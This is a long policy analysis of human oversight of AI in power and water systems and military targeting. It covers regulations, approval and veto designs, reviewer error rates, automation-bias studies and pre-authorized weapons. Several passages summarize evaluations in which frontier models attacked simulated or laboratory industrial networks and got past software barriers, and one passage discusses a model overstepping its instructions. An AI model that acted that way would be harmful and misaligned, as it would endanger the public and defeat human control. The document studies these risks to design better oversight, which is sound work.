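The Act requires risk management and human oversight but not separation. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act does not require a person to approve each action. Its rule that at least two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and not to power or water.

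The Act doesn't always make clear which systems count as safety components. Its preamble describes them as protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, an AI system that monitors water pressure is high-risk, while one that runs the pumps may not be. But the Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover the system running the pumps.

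### Montana's law

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) is much less demanding and does not require separation or approval. If a critical AI system controls a facility in whole or in part, the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy, but may do so after deployment. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

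According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the original bill required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement. An early text of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) also required an annual test of a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI. The enacted law mentions neither shutdown nor fallback. Its main purpose is to protect a "right to compute" from government restrictions, which may explain why it requires so little of infrastructure owners.

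The law requires deployers to consider guidance such as NIST's risk management framework. A careful company would probably plan for a shutdown anyway, but a policy without such a plan could still comply with the law.

### Grid and nuclear regulators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its standards require certified operators at the desks where the grid is run in real time, and emergency plans must provide for load shedding that operators control by hand. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. NERC assumed human authorization when it wrote these rules, but it wasn't thinking of frontier models. A utility might argue that a certified operator who supervises an AI satisfies the rules.

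American nuclear rules come much closer to full separation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. It also requires the protection system, which shuts the reactor down, to be separate enough from the control system that it still protects the reactor adequately if the controls fail. Both requirements are decades older than frontier models and apply to any machine. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations, so these requirements may change.

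Nuclear plants can still use AI away from the controls. In 2024, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant began installing a generative AI tool to help staff search technical documents. That year, American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper advising developers to consider how autonomous an AI system is and how serious its failure would be.

The table applies the rules to the model that wants to cut forty feeders by itself, leaving out the NRC's, which govern reactors.

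| Rule | Legal force | May a frontier model shed the load by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Advised against without a human in the loop |
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 | Yes, if people can oversee, override and stop it |
| Montana's law | Binding | Yes, with a risk management policy |
| NERC's standards | Binding | Unclear, since they assume that operators give the commands |

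None of these rules sets a capability threshold. CISA's warning about language models comes closest, but it applies to a type of AI, so it covers small, weak language models as well as frontier ones.

### Measured gains from AI

Keeping AI away from the controls means giving up some of its benefits, but not all of them. In 2019, Google and its research laboratory DeepMind reported that a model that predicted wind-farm output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of the electricity by about 20 percent, compared with making no advance commitments to the grid. A conventional forecast might have achieved part of that gain. Separation wouldn't have prevented this use, because the model only gave advice.

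The better evidence for direct control comes from cooling Google's data centers, a similar industrial task. In 2016, DeepMind reported that its AI had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Operators at first carried out the AI's recommendations themselves but found this took too much effort. Google therefore let a later version control the cooling directly, and in 2018 reported average energy savings of about 30 percent. A local control system checked each command against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time.

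These are company figures, but they suggest that requiring a person to carry out every adjustment can lose some of the system's benefit. They are weaker evidence for connecting frontier models, because both systems were narrow models trained for one task and a capability line would have permitted them. A cooling mistake also usually leaves more time for correction than a mistaken order to black out a district.

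CISA also mentions possible benefits. In its example, a hypothetical company aims to use AI that predicts generator failures to reduce downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. Such a system only needs to read the generator's data, and an engineer can schedule the repair.

### Frontier models against simulated plants

Attackers can use frontier models whether or not a utility does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this threat partly with Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. The same version completed AISI's other simulation, an attack on a corporate network, in six of ten attempts.

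An earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 also failed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, both models got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than at the control system.

The successful runs are also limited evidence about real plants. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

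A test on real equipment produced a more worrying result. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested frontier models' ability to attack an isolated laboratory network built to resemble a factory. The models met all eight objectives, and in the last test a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the network's edge to its control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models had to wait for human approval before taking any physical action. Security tools slowed them, and in one run a local setting on the equipment blocked a remote attempt to start a motor.

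These models had to break in, but a model with a control-room account would already have the access they were seeking. The results are also a reason not to rely on software barriers to keep a model in the business office, because a model that overstepped its instructions there would face barriers much like those the laboratory models often got past.

Attacks outside the laboratory have so far provided less evidence about AI. In May, the security company Dragos reported an intrusion into Mexican government networks in which commercial AI, mostly Claude, identified a water-management system as a possible route to plant equipment. According to Help Net Security, there was no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. Attackers have also disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed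 those attacks to AI.

### What defenders need from AI

Defenders have a strong reason to want the same models. Several models that AISI used to examine its own systems found critical flaws that its staff had missed, and AISI has since fixed them. AI companies try to deny attackers this help, but utilities can't count on those efforts succeeding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI has other safeguards.

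Most of this defensive work doesn't require control of equipment, because a model can examine a copy of the plant's software and leave the repairs to engineers. The engineers would need to check its findings anyway, since AISI found that reading source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise.

An attack in progress is harder to handle, because 16 minutes may not be enough for staff to understand it and agree on a response. A utility could let a model cut the connection between the business network and the plant without letting it operate any pump or breaker. This increases separation and operators can reverse it, but it can interrupt service if the plant depends on the business network. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution after criminals attacked its business computers, and parts of the eastern United States ran short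 of gasoline. A model that cut the connection on a false alarm could cause a similar shortage, so the utility first has to make sure that the plant can run without its business network.

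## Layered human authorization: design and evidence

Under separation, a frontier model may recommend a strike as long as people decide whether to carry it out. Those people have to catch the model's mistakes. Approvers who read the same screen tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it might seem to.

### What makes an approval real

A person who clicks "approve" may add nothing to the machine's decision. An authorization layer works only if that person meets four conditions:

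1. The person has information about the case that the machine did not filter.
2. The person has time to examine it.
3. The person understands the case, including what the machine can and can't detect.
4. The person can refuse without penalty.

Suppose a program identifies a truck behind a sawmill as a rocket launcher and asks an officer to approve a strike. If she sees only a cropped picture, a short summary and a 94 percent score, she can check only whether they agree with each other, because all three come from the program. To meet the first condition, she needs something else, such as the raw footage or a call to the drone crew. The footage won't help if it takes ten minutes to watch and forty more requests are waiting. Even with enough time, she might not know what a logging truck looks like from above, or that the program often misjudges vehicles under trees. And if her commander asks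 her to explain every refusal but never an approval, she will have an incentive to approve.

Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly wants operators to understand the targeting system and the situation, and to be able to question the machine's output. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) adds that the person must be answerable for the outcome. Accountability gives an approver a reason to be careful, but it can also undermine the freedom to refuse. An officer who expects to be blamed for missing a rocket launcher, but not for killing a truck driver by mistake, will approve doubtful requests.

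Governments may be tempted to settle for less than the four conditions. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. A government could answer that objection by having a person click to approve a thousand strikes a day, which would barely change who gets hit.

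### Approval and veto

An action that requires approval does not happen until a person says yes, while an action subject to a veto goes ahead unless a person says no. Under American policy, a semi-autonomous weapon needs approval, but the operator of a supervised autonomous weapon has only a veto.

An approval rule and a veto rule give the same results if the officer examines every request, but not if she can't keep up. Suppose software sends her 100 strike requests, 10 of them bad, and she has time to examine only 40. Those 40 include 4 bad ones on average, and she catches nine out of ten of the bad requests she examines. Under an approval rule, an average of 0.4 bad strikes go ahead. Under a veto rule, the 6 bad requests she didn't examine also go ahead, for a total of 6.4, sixteen times as many. However, the approval rule also holds up the 54 sound requests she had no time to examine.

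If an enemy jams the officer's radio link or floods her with decoys, strikes stop under an approval rule, but every proposed strike goes through under a veto rule.

Software design can also turn an approval into something close to a veto. If a screen lists thirty targets with every box already ticked, the officer approves whatever she doesn't untick. A stricter screen would make her open each request and record something that isn't in the summary, such as the number of people visible in the footage. That takes longer, but an inspector could later compare her entries with the footage to check whether she had looked.

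A veto makes sense when failing to fire is worse than firing wrongly, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship. The case for one is weaker with the truck behind the sawmill, because the army can usually wait a few minutes for an answer.

### Four designs

Under a two-person rule, nobody may act alone, and each person must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Banks use the rule for vaults, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. It protects well against one person who is corrupt, confused or acting on a forged order, but much less against bad information, since two people can follow the procedure correctly and still fire at the wrong building.

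Split keys use mathematics to enforce a similar rule. Suppose the code that unlocks a launcher is 7. An engineer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of three officers one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two officers can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One officer alone learns nothing about the code, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979, and an army can require any number of officers by using more complicated curves. A frontier model would then have to persuade or deceive several people to get the code. But the launcher checks only that enough officers took part, so they may hand over their points without looking at the target.

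Armies also send riskier decisions to higher ranks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders reportedly had to ask Washington to approve any strike they expected to kill thirty or more civilians. This saves senior officers' time for the hardest cases. It also means that the estimate of civilian deaths determines who reviews the strike. If software underestimates the deaths, a junior officer gets a request that should have gone to a general.

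A military lawyer separately reviews whether the law allows the strike, for instance whether the expected harm to the sawmill workers would be excessive. The lawyer's question differs from the commander's, so the two are less likely to overlook the same thing. In most armies, though, the commander can overrule the lawyer's advice. The review is an authorization layer only if the strike can't go ahead without the lawyer's consent.

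AI may already be weakening this separation. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranks targets in the Maven software and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from that draft is checking the AI's argument using facts it selected.

None of the four designs guarantees that anyone checks the underlying facts. American doctrine has a separate step for this, target vetting, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this step is optional.

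### Three reviewers and one screen

Suppose three reviewers must all approve a strike, and each approves 10 percent of bad requests. If their errors are independent, all three will approve one bad request in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Independence is a lot to ask of people who look at the same screen. If its map puts the truck in the wrong clearing, all three may approve a strike on the wrong clearing. Let *p* be each reviewer's error rate, *n* the number of reviewers and *b* the fraction of errors that come from a cause they share. The chance that a bad request gets through is then roughly

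*P* = *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that the shared cause misleads all the reviewers. The second is the chance that they all make separate mistakes about the same request. With *b* = 0.2, *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 3, the first term is 2 percent and the second is about 0.05 percent. The total is about 2 percent, roughly twenty times what it would be if all errors were independent. This is the same kind of common-cause failure as at the waterworks, but among reviewers instead of safety systems.

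The table shows what happens as the army adds reviewers. The last column assumes that each reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of sound requests, independently of the others.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Bad requests approved, independent errors | Bad requests approved, a fifth of errors shared | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 14% |
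| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 19% |

When reviewers share a fifth of their errors, adding a second reviewer helps a great deal, but by the fourth the benefit is almost gone. No number of reviewers can bring the error rate below *bp*, which is 2 percent here. Halving *b*, the shared fraction, to 0.1 would lower the rate to about 1.1 percent with three reviewers, so an army that can make only one improvement should give its existing reviewers different sources before hiring more.

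Adding reviewers also increases the number of sound requests refused. If 50 of 1,000 strike requests are bad, a single reviewer would let through five bad strikes and block about 48 sound ones. Three reviewers who share some errors would let through about one bad strike and block about 135 sound ones. Whether four fewer wrongful strikes are worth 87 more missed targets depends on what the targets are. The extra review is easier to justify for a building in a town than for a rocket launcher that is about to fire.

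An army could instead require any two approvals out of three. If reviewers' errors were independent, this would let through 2.8 percent of bad requests, compared with 0.1 percent under unanimity. If a fifth of errors were shared, it would let through 3.8 percent rather than 2.1 percent, and it would refuse only 0.7 percent of sound requests. Unanimity therefore improves accuracy much less when reviewers share errors. It is still valuable against a coup because it lets one person block an order by refusing.

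The formula leaves out causes that mislead two reviewers but not the third, and nobody has published a measurement of *b* for officers who approve strikes. Shared causes certainly exist, though. For example, everyone who consults the official American target database misses whatever information it lacks. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that at least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

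An army could measure both quantities by adding invented bad requests to the queue, with a block that prevents them from causing a real strike. Airports test baggage screeners the same way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images. The share of invented requests that each reviewer approves gives *p*. If three reviewers often approve the same ones, *b* is high.

### Experiments with AI advice

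Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output, could be one of those shared causes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds, depending on the round, to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

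People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful. If so, a short introductory course could make officers more likely to trust AI too much.

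But many participants had good reason to change their answers when advised to, because on average they got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. The results are therefore better evidence about who follows AI advice than about how often that advice misleads people.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the civilians 9.0 percent.

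Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For an authorization layer, the more useful figure is how often people follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate this at 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. The margin of error for the cadets' estimate is 4.4 to 12.1 percent. The 10 percent error rate in the calculation above is therefore plausible, although identifying an aircraft in a survey is very different from approving a strike.

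The study gives some evidence that military training helps. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when its testing was unfinished, whereas civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. It is less clear that training in AI was the reason. People's scores for AI background didn't predict their mistakes once the researchers controlled for who was a cadet. The cadets were also less willing to change their answers in general, so they could have followed less bad advice without being any better at judging it.

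Operators can also cause harm through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

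Their experiment probably exaggerates how common such aversion is. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the rounds in which the AI contradicted them, and it counts 516 such rounds. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and got AI advice in four ninths of them, which would make about 524 rounds with advice. The paper's total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

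In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but an officer with a target list usually sees the machine's answer first. She then has no opinion of her own to compare it with, so the experiments may understate the problem. This is another reason to have one analyst watch the footage before reading the model's conclusion.

Reviewers may do worse as the machines they check get better. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors, so that errors get through in 1 percent of cases. If a better program is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, but the reviewer relaxes and catches half the errors, they get through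 in 0.5 percent of cases. The better program is still safer overall, but its reviewer would be much less likely to catch errors it made in an unfamiliar situation.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, faced real decisions of this kind during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* reports that the system's computer misidentified the jet as hostile and that the operator did not override the automated decision in time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, drawing on a 2017 study by John Hawley, says the operator had less than ten seconds.

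The Army then tried to replace this veto with required approval. It ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to act deliberately before a missile could launch. In early April, a tactical director who wanted to be prepared ordered the launchers back to ready status. The system fired automatically and killed an American Navy pilot. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot under the pressure of the moment.

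In the Tornado case, the operator had almost no time, and the label on the radar track came from the same computer whose decision he was supposed to check. The second crew had an extra human step, but the director misunderstood what it did. The step was also in the wrong place, because the order changed the launchers' state and didn't name a target. Requiring someone to approve firing at that particular aircraft might have saved the pilot, though it would also have slowed the crew's response to a real missile.

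Engineers wrote the Patriot's rules by hand, so these deaths are evidence about human supervision of automated weapons in general rather than about frontier models. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths to both human and machine failures, including an organizational habit of relying on the automatic settings. The two cases also don't show how often supervision fails, because shootdowns lead to inquiries, whereas an operator who stops a wrongful launch may leave no public record.

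### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a bombing, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

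Israel's military rejected this account, saying it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements.

If the officer's account is accurate, the check was poorly suited to catching the most likely errors. Confirming that a target was male would not reveal that he merely shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. Even several minutes would have helped little if reviewers only had to confirm the target's sex. An error rate of 10 percent across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked.

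Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and cite a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision came earlier, when a commander decided how sure the system had to be, but that wouldn't show that the later reviews were thorough. Records of how long analysts spent on each person and how many people they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but none are public.

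The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 can't yet serve as evidence on this question. In late October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and that AI's role remained unresolved.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to pass a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt.

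The group says that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time brings clear gains up to about seven. It cites a study on telling friendly forces from enemies and another on drivers. In the driving study, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed people short animated clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People's placement of the cars stopped improving much after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgment of relative speeds was still improving at 20. An officer has to judge more than positions, including whether the people in a picture are soldiers. Five seconds looks short even by the standards of this research, and the group calls it the lower bound of what could work.

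The Patriot cases are central to the group's argument, but they also fit the proposal badly. An operator with just under ten seconds already has more than the proposed minimum, and the law would exempt a system that defends against incoming missiles.

The rule would still have some value because it would make a person's involvement the default and require commanders to justify leaving people out. Investigators could also check compliance from a weapon's electronic logs, which they can't do with a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment". Following the rule would take little time, since five seconds for each of 1,000 targets comes to about 83 minutes for one officer.

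A five-second window adds little delay, but it also leaves little time for review. The officer can look at the picture of the truck, but she can't open the footage or call the drone crew. The law would also have to settle what happens if she doesn't answer in time. The group wants semi-autonomous operation to be the baseline, which implies that the weapon must wait for her approval. But it also describes the window as preserving a chance to intervene, which sounds more like a veto. Under a veto, the attack would go ahead unless she stopped it within five seconds.

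A fixed minimum could also become the normal time. If the law requires five seconds, a contractor may design a screen that takes five seconds to read, and a commander may ask why one officer needs two minutes. A longer minimum for planned strikes, with the clock starting only when the officer opens the evidence, would prevent some of this. The group acknowledges that time alone isn't enough and that officers also need training, well-designed displays and a command culture in which they are expected to question the machine. Its proposal secures a small part of the second condition and leaves the other three to the armed forces.

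### Whether a human in the loop can control the machine

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thinks that human approval usually comes too late. In a modern battle, pilots and ship captains see very little with their own eyes and rely on computers to combine readings from radar, satellites and drones. Breaking Defense, in its account of his argument, writes that a person who gets all the information for a decision from a machine is not really an independent check. In one of its examples, a human still decides whether to retaliate for a North Korean attack on the American power grid, but an AI has wrongly blamed Russia.

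This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, and it is the reason for the first of the four conditions. Approval can still help, because an army can often give reviewers a second source. For example, a scout near the sawmill can look at the truck. But a second source takes time and people, and sometimes none exists, as with a missile that only one radar can detect. In those cases Danzig is probably right, and safety depends on how engineers built the system. He wants them to design in safeguards from the start, modeled on the physical controls on nuclear weapons.

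Another version of the objection is about speed. Hill and Gerras (2024), both professors at the US Army War College, call plans to keep a human in the loop of advanced military AI unrealistic. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They expect the pace of future wars to overwhelm human decision-makers and lead them to take risky shortcuts to keep up.

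Human review may be too slow for drone swarms and missile defence. For planned strikes, its speed depends largely on how many people an army assigns to it. Military Times cites a report that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If three reviewers spent ten minutes each on 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, which 42 people could do in twelve-hour shifts. Kahn and colleagues note that Maven allowed a unit of twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand in 2003. An army that needs nearly two thousand fewer people for targeting can assign 42 people to review. Finding people with the right training may be harder, and some targets will need more than ten minutes, but careful review of planned strikes is still possible.

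Hill and Gerras would let AI systems earn authority by beating the best human experts in rigorous tests. But tests can miss rare cases where a system oversteps its authority, which is one reason to want a person who can refuse. Hill and Gerras's prediction that human approvers will take shortcuts is persuasive, and the Patriot and Lavender accounts are consistent with it. But an army could respond either by removing the approvers or by approving fewer strikes with more care.

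In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose changing the human's role. They regard close control of capable machines as micromanagement and prefer mission command, which many Western armies already use to direct people. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the limits, and trusts subordinates to decide the rest. This would relieve the bottleneck, and it resembles how officers treat a human pilot. But mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the task, and Hepworth and colleagues give a mixed answer on whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant who finds children at the sawmill can work out that the commander wouldn't want the strike, even if the orders never mentioned children. If a frontier model has the same freedom, the commander has to rely on it to work this out, and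 no person is left to refuse the strike if it doesn't.

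## Pre-authorized lethal action: what is approved in advance

If approving each strike takes too long, an army can pre-authorize many at once, before anyone knows what they will hit. A commander sets limits and switches the weapon on, and the weapon selects the individual targets. Whether that counts as a human decision to kill depends largely on how much the commander can foresee when she switches it on.

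### Five limits

The commander can fix five things in advance:

1. The target profile, meaning the sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target
2. The area in which it may strike
3. How long it may keep looking
4. How many strikes it may make
5. The conditions under which it must stop

For the rocket truck in the forest, she might let a drone attack any vehicle with launch rails within five kilometers of the sawmill, between 14:00 and 15:00, no more than twice. She might also tell it to abort if its camera shows people on foot nearby. The drone then determines which vehicle to hit, on which road and at what minute. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper from the British advocacy group Article 36, describes the same division of labor, in which the planners of such an attack "do not stipulate specific times and places" for the use of force.

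Suppose 40 civilian trucks an hour use the roads in that area, and the drone mistakes one civilian truck in 400 for a launcher. With enough munitions, it would hit 0.1 civilian trucks on average in one hour and 0.6 in six hours. In an area with twice the traffic, the six-hour figure would be 1.2. These estimates depend on the error rate, which the enemy or the weather can change. A cap of two strikes would still apply if the error rate were ten times higher.

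A landmine is a crude form of pre-authorization with few limits. Its target profile is a weight on a plate and its area is a single spot, but it may stay active for decades and can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States were already limiting mines in 1907, when a convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once the people who laid them lost control of them.

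### Similar kinds of approval

A commander who approves a single strike also decides before the weapon hits, but she knows what it will hit. This is true even of a fire-and-forget missile, because its crew chose the target, although they can't steer the missile after launch. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. A pilot fires the American HARM missile at a radar, which the missile must find during a short flight. The Israeli Harpy can search for two and a half hours for radars that nobody has located. Launching a Harpy into a search area is pre-authorization because whoever approves the launch doesn't know which radar it will hit, whereas firing a HARM at a chosen radar is approval of one strike.

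A standing order to soldiers is harder to distinguish from pre-authorizing a weapon. "Fire on any car that doesn't stop at this checkpoint" also approves a class of actions, in one place, for as long as the order lasts. But a soldier who sees children in the car and a driver pumping the brakes can hold his fire, and he is responsible for the choice. Britain's military manual, which Sari cites, applies the duty to take precautions even to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. This safeguard often fails, since frightened soldiers do shoot families at checkpoints, but a pre-authorized weapon lacks it entirely.

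### What the approver knows

The table gives what the approver knows about five weapons at the moment of approval.

| Weapon | Kind of target | Which target | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun on automatic | Fast objects heading for the ship | Unknown | Close to the ship | While the gun is on automatic |
| Munition that hunts radars | Radars on a stored list | Unknown | In the search area | Within hours |
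| Drone that locked on before losing its link | One vehicle | Known | Near where the operator last saw it | Within seconds |
| Swarm with a mission | Several listed kinds | Unknown | In the search area | Before the deadline |
| AI agent that assigns targets | Whatever serves the goal | Unknown | Anywhere its weapons can reach | Until someone withdraws the order |

The person approving a more modern weapon doesn't always know less about what it will hit. The drone over Ukraine is newer than the ship's gun, but its operator knows exactly what it will hit.

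### A ship's gun on automatic

More than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted the Phalanx gun, according to Sari. A captain who switches it to automatic doesn't know which missile it will shoot at, or whether one will come. But on open water, few things fly fast toward a warship except missiles and friendly aircraft, and the captain can warn the aircraft away.

The ICRC reports that armed forces generally aim autonomous weapons at military objects such as missiles and radars, mostly keep them away from civilians, and nearly always have an operator who can intervene. American policy exempts many defensive guns from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

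Even this approval can cover targets nobody intended. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when Iraq fired a missile toward nearby ships. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

### A munition that hunts radars

The Harpy flies to an area that its crew has chosen and circles there. It compares each radar signal it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defense radars and dives if it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

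The approver can be fairly sure what kind of object the Harpy will hit, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defense radar. Sari notes that the Harpy recognizes its target by the same feature that makes the object a target. Software that recognizes trucks by their outline lacks this advantage, because a truck's shape doesn't show who is using it.

The approver knows much less about what will be near the radar. In two and a half hours, a radar on a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel 100 kilometers. Its crew may park beside a village clinic, which the Harpy can't detect because the clinic emits no radar signal. The approver can manage this risk only by choosing the search area. She can rule out a clinic before launch if she picks empty desert, but in a district with twenty villages she is accepting a risk to people whose location she doesn't know.

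### Drones that lose their link

Most strike drones in Ukraine need a radio link to an operator, and Russian jamming often cuts it just before impact. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report from August 2026, describes the usual remedy, target lock. The operator finds and marks a target in the video feed, and software then follows it and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. The Hornet drone, which communicates through a Starlink terminal, can lose its link even without jamming, because a steep dive sometimes turns the antenna away from the satellite.

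Target lock is closer to a fire-and-forget missile than to pre-authorization, because a person has chosen the vehicle. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone covers the last 300 meters in about 11 seconds, and little usually changes in that time. But the operator can no longer call the drone off, even if the driver climbs out with his hands up.

This still seems to be the normal arrangement. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that people fly Ukraine's drones manually until neural networks take over the final approach. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyzes combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said every system on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a considerable degree. But the technology is easy to spread. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the TFL-1, a module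 that adds target lock to various existing drones.

If the link fails before anyone has marked a target, the drone has to turn back or find a target itself. A specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes the second option, which is pre-authorization: the operator guides the drone to the area where a target should be, and the drone then searches for and identifies the target alone. The specialist warns that an error during a 200-kilometer flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

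Operation Spiderweb may have included something similar. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal kept to a planned route and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. The operators knew that the route ended at a military airfield full of bombers. If the same instructions were used on a public road, there would be many more civilians and civilian property that the drones could hit.

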